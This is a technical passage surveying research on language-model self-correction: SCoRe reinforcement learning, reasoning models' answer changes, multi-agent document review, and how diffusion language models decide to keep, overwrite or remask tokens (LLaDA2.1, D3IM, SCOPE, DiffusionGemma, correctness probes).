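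Researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. Before fine-tuning, this review lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on either its own successful corrections or wrong solutions paired with separately generated correct ones. They also tested versions of both with added examples in which a correct answer stayed correct.

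| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Successful corrections, plus correct answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong and correct solutions paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Wrong and correct solutions paired, plus correct answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

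The last two columns convert the paper's figures, which are shares of all problems, into shares of the wrong and right first answers.

Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers corrected never rose much above its original 10%, and the last version changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the text differed between the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

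Fine-tuning a model on example revisions can cause behaviour collapse, in which the model improves its first attempt and then repeats it with few or no changes. This lets it closely match the example revisions without learning to find errors. Examples in which a correct answer stays correct strengthen this tendency. The resulting model leaves errors unchanged whether or not it has any information about them.

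The examples also contained the wrong kind of errors. They came from the model before training, and its mistakes changed as it learned. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the new ones it was producing.

Kumar and colleagues' solution, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on attempts that the model generates during training, so it always practises on its current mistakes. Training has two stages:

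1. The model earns rewards for correct second attempts, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by getting better at first attempts and has to learn to make useful changes.
2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, with a bonus for progress from the first to the second. Repeating an answer earns no such bonus, even if the answer is right.

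Reviewing its answers lowered the original model's accuracy on mathematics by 11.2 percentage points. After SCoRe training, review raised accuracy by about 4.4 points. The 15.6-point improvement reported for SCoRe is the difference between these two effects, so the trained model gains much less from review than that figure suggests.

Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to correct itself. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied a common form of it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them 100 wrong solutions from each of two mathematics tests to correct. The training produced neither self-correction in Korean nor better Korean reasoning. This suggests that a model needs some ability to solve the problems before training can teach it to correct its solutions. The result is not evidence against SCoRe, because the training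 did not use SCoRe's two stages.

### Second thoughts in reasoning models

*First Try Matters* found that reasoning models mostly confirm their answers. The study examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and the researchers compared each of these answers with the next.

In most cases, less than 2% of the comparisons showed a change from wrong to right, but this figure understates how often the models corrected their errors, because it also counts answers that were already right. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%. This gain of 3.5 points equals 19% of its wrong first answers. Across the eight models, this share ranged from 7% to 19%. The true repair rates are probably somewhat higher, since the models also changed some right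 answers to wrong ones.

The models also did more checking on easier problems. One of them, Magistral Small, stated a possible answer 9.3 times per solution on a fairly easy test and 3.9 times on a harder one.

Training on solutions with more checking helped mainly by improving the first answer. Researchers fine-tuned two small models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first statement of an answer to the sixth. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while later checking added only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

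Showing the models more successful corrections did not help either. *First Try Matters* varied the share of training solutions in which a wrong answer became right, from none to all of them. In every version, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%. Tsui's finding that fine-tuning on reasoning traces greatly increased correction seems to contradict this, but Tsui compared models with and without such training, whereas every version in *First Try Matters* included some checking. Tsui's main results also came from planted errors, which are often easier to correct than a model's own.

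More recent work also finds that spontaneous changes of mind are rare. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that these changes did not reliably help, even when the model was uncertain. Cueing models to reconsider and answer again raised accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

Those counts imply that the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and replaced about 23% of the right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the first attempt had produced about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Chance alone does not explain the gain, because if the models had answered again with the same probabilities, about as many answers would have changed in each direction. On crossword clues, the numbers of changes in each direction were nearly equal, at 5,380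 and 5,004.

*FoE* (2026) goes further and argues that a large reasoning model's first solution is its best. If so, the model is often right to keep it. None of these studies shows whether a model that confirmed a wrong answer had any information that the answer was wrong.

### Did the models see the contradictions they left out?

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, does claim to have found such information. Fukui tested how well language models review long documents when software splits the work among several copies of a model, called agents, and combines their findings into one report. Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four documents. In a software contract, for example, one section capped liability at 200%, while another removed the cap for data breaches.

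Nine of the ten model configurations found 62% to 79% of the contradictions when a single agent read the whole document. When five agents each reviewed different sections, the same nine found 0% to 26%. The original instructions referred to sections that did not match the documents. When Fukui corrected the instructions and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, the detection rate still fell from 87.5% with one agent to 15.0% with five.

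An agent that reads only one of two conflicting sections can't see the conflict, so this drop doesn't have to be due to reluctance. Fukui makes a stronger claim about a run in which Opus 4.7 reported none of the contract's four contradictions. The agents had been asked for private notes during the task, and Fukui argues that these notes show they had seen the problem but didn't treat it as important. Fukui compares this to anosodiaphoria, a neurological condition in which patients acknowledge an impairment but are indifferent to it.

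The quoted notes do not support that reading, because they are about fairness. One describes the contract as "not balanced" and contains the words "every asymmetry tilts the same way." The other compares several sections, including the liability cap and the ownership terms, and describes them all as favouring the same party. Whether a contract favours one side is a separate question from whether its clauses contradict each other. Neither note mentions that another clause removes the cap, or identifies any of the other three contradictions.

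In another run, Grok-4 also missed all four contradictions, although it had found two of them when working alone. The agents spent the end of that discussion talking about an absent colleague and how their group was working. According to Fukui, the contradictions never became objects of attention, meaning the agents did not notice them.

The detection rates also suggest that the agents had lost information. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.7 found 76.9% of the contradictions when working alone but 26.2% when working as a group of agents, and the group's sensitivity (d′) was only 0.66. Fukui gives no false-alarm rate for the single agent, but even a rate of 30% would put its d′ at about 1.3, so a stricter criterion for reporting contradictions can't fully explain the drop.

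Fukui also tried to measure how often the reports gave false reassurance about a missed contradiction, but the automated judge was too unreliable, with a precision of 17% to 50%. The claim that agents saw the problems and ignored them therefore rests on a few selected runs. Better evidence would be a private note stating that the 200% cap and the unlimited liability for data breaches can't both apply, followed by a report that omits the conflict.

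## How diffusion language models decide whether to change a written token

On every pass, a diffusion language model computes probabilities for each position, and the program that runs it applies a fixed rule to those probabilities to determine which tokens stay. An error can therefore remain because of the model's predictions, the rule, or both. The probabilities provide a better record of how close the model came to changing an error than chatbots, which usually leave no such record.

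### When accepted tokens never change

*Finish First, Perfect Later* (Tian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure that LLaDA and another open model, Dream, use to fill their masks. On each pass, the model predicts a token for every mask, and the program accepts the predictions the model is most certain of and masks the rest again. With 256 positions and 64 passes, it accepts about four tokens per pass. The model uses the accepted tokens as fixed context for everything it fills in later.

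Filling several positions at once canumulatively cause errors, because the model predicts each token without access to the tokens chosen for the other positions. Suppose a sentence could end with "in Paris, France" or "in Rome, Italy". If the program fills in the city and the country on the same pass, the result can be "in Paris, Italy". The mismatch may be easy to detect on the next pass, but by then both words are fixed.

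*Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model still computes probabilities for these visible words, but the standard program discards those probabilities. An error that remains after this procedure is therefore not evidence that the model failed to detect it.

The discarded probabilities may not be very reliable, though. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, explain that standard training scores the model only on masked positions:

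loss = −Σ log p(correct token at position i | partly masked text), summed over the masked positions i

The visible tokens in the training text are always correct, so the model is never trained to replace a wrong visible token or to keep a correct one with errors around it.

### LLaDA2.1's editing rule

LLaDA2.1 does use its predictions for visible tokens. The rule that Bie and colleagues gave it has two thresholds, one for filling masks and one for editing. On each pass, the program looks at the most likely token at every position and its probability p:

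- If the position is masked and p is above the filling threshold, the program writes the token.
- If the position holds a different token and p is above the editing threshold, the program overwrites that token.
- Otherwise, the position stays as it is.

In the model's higher-quality mode, the filling threshold is 0.7 and the editing threshold is 0.5. Suppose the text reads "5 + 8 = 16", and consider the position that holds the 6. The probabilities below are invented.

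| | Current token, 6 | Best rival, 3 | Next rival, 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.10 | The program writes 3 |
| Case 2 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.40 | The 6 stays |
| Case 3 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 | The 6 stays |

In case 2, the 6 has a probability of only 4%, a fifth of its probability in case 1, but it stays because no other token has a probability above 50%. In case 3, the 6 is doubtful but still the most likely token, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

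The rule changes a token only when the model has a strong replacement for it, so deciding whether to edit and choosing the repair are a single step. It never checks the current token's probability directly. A model can therefore assign a token a very low probability, which is a clear signal of error, and still leave it unchanged if no replacement is strong enough.

*Targeted Remasking* calls this correction inertia and gives an extreme example. In the sentence "He felt very purple," the small version of LLaDA2.1 gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002. The most likely alternatives were "sad" at 0.12 and "happy" at 0.11, so the rule made no edit. Yao (2026) adds milder examples in *Remask, Don't Replace*. In a sentence about medicine, the wrong verb "eat" had a probability of 0.41 and "take" had 0.25, as in case 3. In another, the model gave "water" a higher probability than the "gasoline"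 in the text, but only by 0.27 to 0.16.

Yao wrote these test sentences by hand, and the model would almost never write "purple" there itself, so the tests show that the rule can fail this way but not how often it does.

Lowering the threshold could introduce other errors. It would have to be below 0.12 to remove "purple", and the program would then write "sad" even if the person was happy. The program can already edit too early. In one reading question from *Targeted Remasking*, the answer was 857 and the model had correctly written the 8. Before enough of the surrounding text was in place, the program replaced the 8 with a 6, which had a probability of 0.64 at that point.

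Editing helps overall. Yao found that the small model solved 86.6% of 1,319 school mathematics problems without correction and 89.5% with LLaDA2.1's rule.

Some errors also remain because a block closes too early. Bie and colleagues tested the mode that reopens earlier blocks, using the model's faster settings on ten benchmarks. The average score rose from 70.7 to 72.7 in the large version and from 57.6 to 58.2 in the small one. The model used more passes per token in this mode, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

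### Replacing a token or blanking it

Yao divides correction into a detector, which flags doubtful tokens, and an action, which changes them. The proposed detector flags any visible token whose own probability is below 0.7, even if there is no good replacement. The action is remasking, in which the program turns the token back into a blank and the model fills it again on a later pass. To prevent endless loops, the program blanks each position at most three times and never blanks more than half of the editable positions at once.

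This detector would flag the 6 in all three cases above. Yao combined it and two other detectors with both actions, again on the school mathematics problems.

| Detector | Accuracy when replacing | Accuracy when blanking |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has a probability above 0.5 | 89.54% | 89.76% |
| The current token has a probability below 0.7 | 89.39% | 91.13% |
| The current token is sensitive to hiding parts of the context | 87.11% | 88.86% |

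Blanking a flagged token worked better than overwriting it immediately with every detector, but with LLaDA2.1's own detector the difference was only about three problems. This makes sense, because that detector flags a token only when a strong replacement is available. The low-probability detector also flags tokens that have no strong rival, and overwriting those immediately means writing a weak guess.

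Blanking may help because it removes a misleading word from the context, or because it delays the new choice until more of the text has been filled in. To separate these effects, Yao blanked the flagged tokens and refilled them immediately. Accuracy was 89.99%, between the results for replacing and for delayed refilling. Both effects may therefore contribute, but neither difference was statistically significant.

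The low-probability detector makes blanking efficient, but it isn't essential for high accuracy. Blanking random tokens reached 91.28% accuracy but needed about five times as many passes. Blanking with the detector still took 2.2 times as many passes as LLaDA2.1's editing on these problems.

When a flagged token is blanked, the model usually fills in the same token again. With a stricter detector that flagged every token with a probability below 0.9, only 1.2% of the blanked positions received a different token. The unchanged tokens may have been correct, or they may have been errors for which the model had no better answer, and a low probability alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

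With one set of thresholds, remasking improved the score on 15 of 17 benchmarks and lowered it by at most 0.12 points on the other two. On the school mathematics test, it corrected 56 answers that editing had got wrong and got 35 wrong that editing had got right. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, Yao had used the same test to choose the settings, so the result looks better than it is.

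The benefit of remasking also depends on the set-up. *Targeted Remasking*, an earlier paper by Yao, reports a gain of 5.92 points on CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems. It attributes 79.9% of the errors there to last-mile corruption, in which the reasoning is right but the final answer is garbled, and reports that remasking repaired 59.4% of these cases. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, the gain on CMATH is 0.09 points. The way the earlier experiment ran the model probably caused many of the garbled answers.

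### Learning where to edit

Yao's method works without further training. Other researchers have trained models to make the keep-or-change decision themselves.

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models*, let the model predict a mask as well as ordinary tokens. The program replaces a visible token with the mask whenever the model gives the mask a higher probability than the token, so the rule needs no fixed threshold. The model is trained to predict the mask for a wrong token and to repeat a correct one. It can therefore mark "purple" as wrong without favoring either "sad" or "happy" as a replacement.

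Zheng and colleagues add a separate component that scores how likely each visible token is to be wrong. The program edits the positions with the highest scores, up to a set number, and the main model predicts what to write there. They train both parts on text in which the model's own wrong guesses have replaced some of the correct tokens.

When the model filled one Sudoku cell per pass, it solved 98.3% of puzzles with their method and 98.1% with the best method without edits. When it filled 32 cells per pass, it solved 71.6% and 57.4%, respectively. Revision helped most when the model wrote many tokens at once, which is also when the mismatches described earlier are most likely.

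Delaying a diffusion language model's edits until later passes improved accuracy and more than halved the number of changed tokens. Removing the part of training that teaches the model to keep correct tokens markedly reduced accuracy. A model that rarely edits may therefore have learned to leave correct text alone.

### Rechecking tokens without a detector

Tolerator, a method by Tian and colleagues, rechecks randomly chosen tokens instead of trying to identify the wrong ones. It first fills in the whole text in the standard way, using half of the available passes. On each remaining pass, it blanks some of the tokens, starting at 80% and gradually falling to 40%, and has the model predict them again from the rest. Tian and colleagues call this cross-validation because each token is sometimes checked and sometimes used as context for checking others.

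With the same total number of passes, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 29.0 to 34.6 for Dream and from 21.3 to 24.5 for LLaDA. The method also discourages the model from ending its first draft early, which may account for some of the gain. The improvement shows that the model could fix many of the errors it had accepted. It doesn't show that the model had detected them, because the program chose the tokens at random, and this can fix an error without detecting it, just as answering a question again can.

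Yao's targeted remasking had almost no effect on the same two families of models. It changed accuracy on school mathematics by −0.30 points in Dream and +0.08 in the base version of LLaDA. Yao attributes this to the models' lack of training in correction, but Tolerator helped models that lacked it too. Another likely reason is that Yao gave these models 256 passes to write 256 tokens, and writing one token per pass leaves few mismatches between simultaneous predictions to repair. Tian and colleagues averaged Tolerator's results over runs with 4 to 256 passes, so many of their drafts contained such mismatches.

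### Preservation bias

If the program is what stops a standard model from correcting itself, removing the restriction should help. Yu and colleagues tested this with a sampler, a rule for turning predictions into text, which they call D3IM. On pass t of T, for a text of L positions, it works as follows:

1. The model predicts a token for every position, including those that already hold one.
2. The program ranks the predictions by probability.
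3. It keeps the top L × t ÷ T predictions, rounded down, and blanks every other position.

A written token stays only if the model predicts it again with enough confidence for it to rank high enough to be kept. Otherwise, the program overwrites or blanks it.

This made the unmodified LLaDA worse on all four benchmarks. With 64 passes, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 55.3% to 48.0%. The model had enough chances to edit, and it used them. On one problem it made 274 changes, but most of them switched the same positions back and forth between a word and a line break.

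Yu and colleagues trace the failure to preservation bias, the tendency of a model to reproduce wrong tokens it has already written. They took positions where LLaDA's confident prediction was wrong, wrote that prediction into the text and had the model predict the position again. It repeated the wrong token 70.1% of the time, gave the correct one 9.2% of the time and switched to a different wrong token the other 20.7%. They argue that the model treats visible tokens as correct because its training didn't include its own errors.

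The model chose these tokens when the positions were blank, so it would probably choose many of them again even if it could not see them, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the 70.1%. Blanking the positions again and repeating the prediction would show how much seeing the tokens adds to that figure.

The proposed remedy, SCOPE, trains the model on its own mistakes. SCOPE masks part of an ordinary text and has the model predict the missing tokens. It then writes in the 30% of predictions with the highest confidence, right or wrong, and leaves the other positions masked. The model learns to restore the original text at both the filled and the masked positions. The training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor and adjusted weights equal to 0.6% of the model's size.

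After SCOPE training, the model repeated the wrong token only 17.0% of the time and gave the correct one 50.2% of the time. Benchmark accuracy rose too, but only with the matching sampler. All figures below are for 64 passes.

| Test | Original model, standard sampler | Original model, D3IM | SCOPE, standard sampler | SCOPE, D3IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.3% | 48.0% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
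| Harder mathematics | 18.8% | 17.8% | 19.2% | 23.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 14.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 29.3% |

The test of wrong tokens contains no correct tokens, so it can't show by itself whether SCOPE raised the model's sensitivity or only lowered its criterion. The benchmark results suggest that sensitivity rose, since a model that just changed more tokens of every kind would have spoilt much of its correct text. More standard training did not help, leaving accuracy with D3IM at 46.2% on school mathematics.

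Overwriting tokens directly seems to be harmful mainly when a model has not learned to correct its own errors, which qualifies Yao's case for blanking. When Yu and colleagues restricted D3IM to blanking tokens instead of overwriting them, the original model's accuracy on 200 mathematics problems rose from 47.0% to 63.0%. The same restriction lowered the SCOPE model's accuracy from 70.5% to 66.0%.

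Zheng and colleagues found that training a model to keep correct visible tokens was essential, whereas SCOPE worked better without a loss on the original text that stayed visible. These findings are compatible because many of the predictions that SCOPE writes into the text are correct, so training still teaches the model to keep correct tokens that it predicted itself.

The evidence for preservation bias comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, with a single run of each experiment. The SCOPE model with D3IM also did not always outscore the original model with the standard sampler. On a second programming test with 256 passes, it scored 36.6%, while the original scored 39.2%.

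Yu and colleagues suggest another reason errors may persist in diffusion models. Unlike a left-to-right model, a diffusion model recomputes a token's probability on every pass, using the text on both sides. If the model writes a wrong answer and then an explanation that fits it, it may give that answer a higher probability than it did at first.

### How DiffusionGemma revises its canvas

In DiffusionGemma, as in D3IM, any token on the canvas can be replaced. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the prompt, the canvas and a summary of its predictions from the previous pass. This summary blends the representations of the likely tokens at each position, so a token can influence the next pass without appearing on the canvas. The program then draws a new candidate for every position.

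To choose which candidates to keep, the program uses entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain of a token and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. It sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts as many as it can while

(sum of the accepted entropies) − (largest accepted entropy) ≤ 0.1

Suppose five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. The program adds up the entropies of the positions it accepts, leaving out the highest, and keeps the total within a limit. It accepts the first four because their total is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08. Accepting the fifth would raise the total to 0.38, which is over the limit, so the program puts a random token there instead. It starts the selection over on the next pass.

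This procedure would be unlikely to keep "purple". The token would have to be drawn again at random, with a probability of 0.00002, and the finished text uses the most likely token at each position. The errors that remain in DiffusionGemma's output should therefore mostly be tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, whereas LLaDA2.1's rule can leave doubtful tokens in place.

The clearest case of self-correction is the question about how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, where the model's answer gives the count before the reasoning. On pass 3, the predictions were split about equally between texts with a one-digit count and texts with a two-digit count, and the most likely two-digit count was 12. On pass 4, the model chose 9. Over the next three passes, it worked out the square roots of the limits and changed the count to 8, with much higher confidence. Engels and colleagues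 call this retroactive self-correction and treat 9 as an error, although 9 is correct if 400 (20²) is included.

Engels and colleagues also saw the model fail to correct itself. It sometimes "locks in" an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning has settled, which makes the answer hard to change. This is common when the correction has a different number of tokens, because everything after it would have to move along the canvas. Changing 12 to 9 requires this shift, unlike changing 9 to 8. Lock-in also occurs when the lengths match, so shifting doesn't fully explain it.

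They suggest that self-correction may depend on the model staying uncertain about the answer until it has finished the reasoning. This fits the square numbers example, where the model was only moderately confident in 9. They did not test the idea, for example by making the model more or less certain of an early answer.

Another of their examples shows that a model can rank a suitable replacement among its top predictions without writing it. They asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the next terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". In some runs, "Gold" never rose above the second or third most likely token, so the 3 stayed. Engels and colleagues think this may also be lock-in. The 3 was a correct intermediate step, but a wrong digit could persist in the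 same way.

Once the canvas is frozen, the program adds it to the prompt and starts a new canvas, so any later correction has to appear in new text. A wrong count with a matching explanation can be frozen as easily as a correct one.

These are individual examples, and Engels and colleagues do not establish how often such behaviour occurs or what triggers it. They also ask how often the model settles on an answer and then writes reasoning to justify it. If this is common, the reasoning would often not reveal a wrong answer, because the model would have written it to support that answer.

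### When correctness becomes readable

The rules in this section use only the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but its activations might contain an earlier or clearer signal of error. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) looked for such a signal in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They recorded activations at seven points during 128 passes and trained probes on them to predict whether the finished output would be correct.

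| Task | AUROC on the first pass | Highest AUROC on later passes |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | About 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Programming | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

On the first pass, the answer consists entirely of masks, so the probe can't be detecting an error in it. Chiu and Liu conclude that this early signal mostly reflects how hard the prompt is. A probe on a left-to-right model that had read only the prompt did about as well on most tasks. They also generated five versions of each JSON output and chose among them using the probe's first-pass scores, but this brought no improvement.

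The later increase is more relevant to error detection because it shows that information about the result builds up as the model writes, especially on tasks that need reasoning. Some of this information may be about length, since matching outputs by length lowered the AUROC by up to 0.09. The probes still did better than simple measures of the model's confidence. However, LLaDA and Dream normally don't change a token after accepting it, so most of the text can no longer be corrected by the time a late signal appears.

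Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, controlled for difficulty by comparing programs that passed and failed tests for the same problem. Across six diffusion models, the highest probe AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. They also made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". In one model, DiffuCoder, a probe separated the passing from the failing versions with an AUROC of 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another. The signal therefore reflects more than style, although it is fairly weak for such small errors.

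The activations added little to what the model's confidence already showed. On programs that DiffuCoder wrote, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, and a score based on the entropy of the model's predictions had one of 0.838. This comparison covered only 19 problems.

Miglani and colleagues then steered DiffuCoder along the probe's direction while it wrote programs. Without steering, 43.3% of the programs passed their tests. Steering towards "passing" lowered this to 38.8%, and steering towards "failing" lowered it to 29.8%. Steering along random directions by the same amount had almost no effect, with 42.9% of programs passing on average.

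They suggest that a general signal of failure is too coarse to guide a repair. One program may need a different loop condition and another an extra line, but the probe gives both the same label. Like the steering tests by Yuan and colleagues, this experiment measured only whether the results were right, so it does not show whether the signal influences which tokens the model keeps.

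## Why an editor can notice random corruption and miss plausible errors

The errors in a diffusion model's training text affect how well its probabilities reveal a wrong token. LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by restoring randomly replaced tokens, but most of the mistakes it makes when writing are plausible. It can therefore be good at correcting random replacements and still leave its own mistakes unchanged.

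### Three kinds of training

Standard masked training gives a model no practice with visible errors, so it doesn't teach the model to assign a lower probability to a visible token when that token is wrong. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a pretrained model of this kind gave a probability of about 50% to random vocabulary tokens in the middle of ordinary text. A model with only masked training detected only 3.5% of the wrong tokens, even with a program that could revise visible tokens.

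Training on random corruption gives the model practice it would otherwise lack in correcting wrong tokens. LLaDA2.1's version of this training also counts the unchanged visible tokens towards the loss, so the model learns to keep tokens that are already correct.

SCOPE and the method of Zheng and colleagues train the model to correct its own drafts. The errors in this training are more realistic because they are the model's own wrong guesses.

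Plausible errors are harder to notice partly because they lead the model to write surrounding text that agrees with them. *Targeted Remasking* illustrates this with a passage about France. When "banana" replaces "France", the model becomes less sure of the next words and gives "Eiffel" a probability of 0.33. When "Japan" replaces "France", the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91, and once "Tokyo" is in the text, "Japan" looks correct.

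### What an ideal editor would learn from random corruption

Bayes' rule shows what a perfect learner would conclude from random corruption. Let e be the expected share of corrupted tokens, V the size of the vocabulary and p the probability of a particular token given the rest of the text. The token could have reached its position in two ways. It could be the original, which has probability (1 − e) × p, or it could be a random replacement, which has probability e × (1/V). Dividing the second by the first gives the odds of corruption:

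odds = [e ÷ (1 − e)] × [(1 ÷ V) ÷ p]

The exact formula has one more factor, 1 − p, which is close to 1 for unlikely tokens. The examples below are idealised calculations that use invented probabilities and assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Visible token | p | e | Odds of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong digit | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.00006 |
| Absurd word | 0.00000001 | 0.1 | 111 |
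| Absurd word on a canvas that looks finished | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The ideal editor assigns a very high probability of error to the absurd word and a very low one to the wrong digit. When e is 0.1, it treats a token as a likely error only if p is below about one in 900,000.

The model would keep the wrong digit even if it could work out the right one. Suppose the right digit has a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.02. At a blank position, the model would prefer the right digit by 45 to 1. With the wrong digit visible, the odds are about 20,000 to 1 in favour of keeping it, because a random draw from 100,000 tokens would hardly ever produce that digit. Keeping it is the best decision for the training text, but a poor one when the model wrote the digit itself.

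The table's last row shows the effect of the expected error rate, e. If the amount of corruption varies in training, a model can estimate e from how much of the canvas looks wrong. When everything else looks right, e is low, and even an absurd word may have only a 50% chance of being an error. All possible replacements share that 50%, so none could pass LLaDA2.1's editing threshold of 0.5.

In signal detection terms, changing e shifts the criterion because it multiplies the odds for every token by the same factor. Sensitivity depends on how much lower p is for wrong tokens than for correct ones. That difference is small for a model's own errors because those tokens were likely enough for the model to write them.

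An ideal editor would nearly always give a visible token a probability close to 0 or 1, but real models are less extreme. LLaDA2.1, for example, gave the misplaced "gasoline" a probability of 0.16. Networks evidently generalise from absurd errors to milder ones, so the calculation explains the direction of the problem better than its size.

When the model trains on its own drafts, q replaces 1/V, where q is the probability that an error at this position would be this particular token. If q is 0.2 for the wrong digit, its odds of corruption rise from 0.00006 to about 1.1. The probability q can be higher than p because the model sees less of the surrounding text when it writes the draft than when it checks it. If the model has no more information when checking than it had when drafting, q and p are about equal. The odds are then about e ÷ (1 − e) for every token, and the model can't tell errors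 from correct text.

### Finding one wrong token in a program

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measures how well diffusion models locate an error in complete text. Its Code Revision Benchmark starts from correct Python programs and replaces one to five tokens with others of the same kind and length. In a function that tests for prime numbers, for instance, it might change "n % k == 0" to "n % k != 0", or "n < 2" to "n < 0". The benchmark keeps only the altered programs that fail their tests, so each one contains a real fault.

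The model reads the whole program once and gives every token a probability. For repair, the software running the model blanks every token whose probability is 0.9 or less, and the model fills the blanks. The results below are for a single wrong token. The gap is the average probability of correct tokens minus that of wrong ones.

| Model | Gap | Error has the lowest probability | Error is among the five lowest | Programs repaired in one step |
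|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 9.4% | 59.0% | 77.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 17.8% | 77.0% | 55.2% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 14.7% | 50.9% | 14.3% |

Dream was the worst at singling out the error but repaired the most programs. The repair procedure can blank an error whose probability is 0.9 or lower, even if some correct tokens have lower probabilities. Blanking correct tokens as well does little harm if the model can restore them. The repair rate is therefore a poor measure of how precisely a model locates an error.

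The models probably didn't fail because the code was unfamiliar. When Zhang and colleagues planted one wrong token in programs that each model had itself written correctly, none of the three models repaired more than 58% of them. More steps did not always help. Dream's repair rate fell from 52.8% after one step to 42.7% after four.

To improve detection, they trained models on text with masks and random corruption. Each visible token had a 10% chance of being wrong. The loss was

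loss = L_mask + 0.1 × L_wrong

where L_mask is the average loss at masked positions and L_wrong the average loss at corrupted ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the same data with masks alone. These are the results for LLaDA-8B:

| Training | Gap | Error has the lowest probability | Repaired in one step | Repaired in four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.265 | 16.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
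| Masks | 0.402 | 15.2% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| Masks and random corruption | 0.777 | 60.8% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

The first two measures cover one of the benchmark's four sets of programs, and the repair rates cover all four. Practice on visible errors made the largest difference. More practice on masks did not help the model single out the error in that one set, but over all four sets it raised the share from 17.3% to 39.3%. After training with corruption, the share was 69.1%, and the average probability was 0.192 for wrong tokens and 0.969 for correct ones. Repairs fell between one step and four mostly because the model added a formatting marker to many programs, which made the scoring software treat them as empty.

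This loss excludes correct visible tokens. Every visible token it counts is wrong, so an ideal learner would end up rejecting all visible tokens. The model did not get that far because it trained for only 2,000 steps.

Adding a loss for correct visible tokens made the 0.5B model less likely to edit. The share of programs in which no token qualified for blanking rose from 44% to 53%. Between one step and four, the repair rate rose from 19.7% to 20.5% without the added loss but fell from 20.4% to 18.2% with it. The effect is modest and comes from one training run per version.

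### When the wrong token is plausible

The benchmark's errors resemble the training noise because both are chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second version with more plausible errors. They blanked a position, had the original 0.5B model predict it, and inserted the most likely wrong token of the same kind. In one program, this changed "distance < threshold" to "distance >= threshold". On one set of programs, the new wrong operators were about 975 times as likely in context as randomly chosen ones.

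| Training of the 0.5B model | Random error has the lowest probability | Plausible error has the lowest probability | Random errors repaired | Plausible errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.8% | 9.3% | 25.9% | 21.2% |
| Masks | 14.7% | 9.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Masks and random corruption | 22.2% | 12.9% | 28.8% | 21.9% |

Training with random corruption still helped, but its advantage over masks alone fell by about half in locating the error, from 7.5 percentage points to 3.6, and by less in four-step repair, from 4.5 points to 3.3. For plausible operator errors, the trained model repaired slightly fewer programs in four steps than the original, 18.7% against 19.4%. A changed comparison can still look like ordinary code, so finding the mistake requires checking the code against the description of what the function should do.

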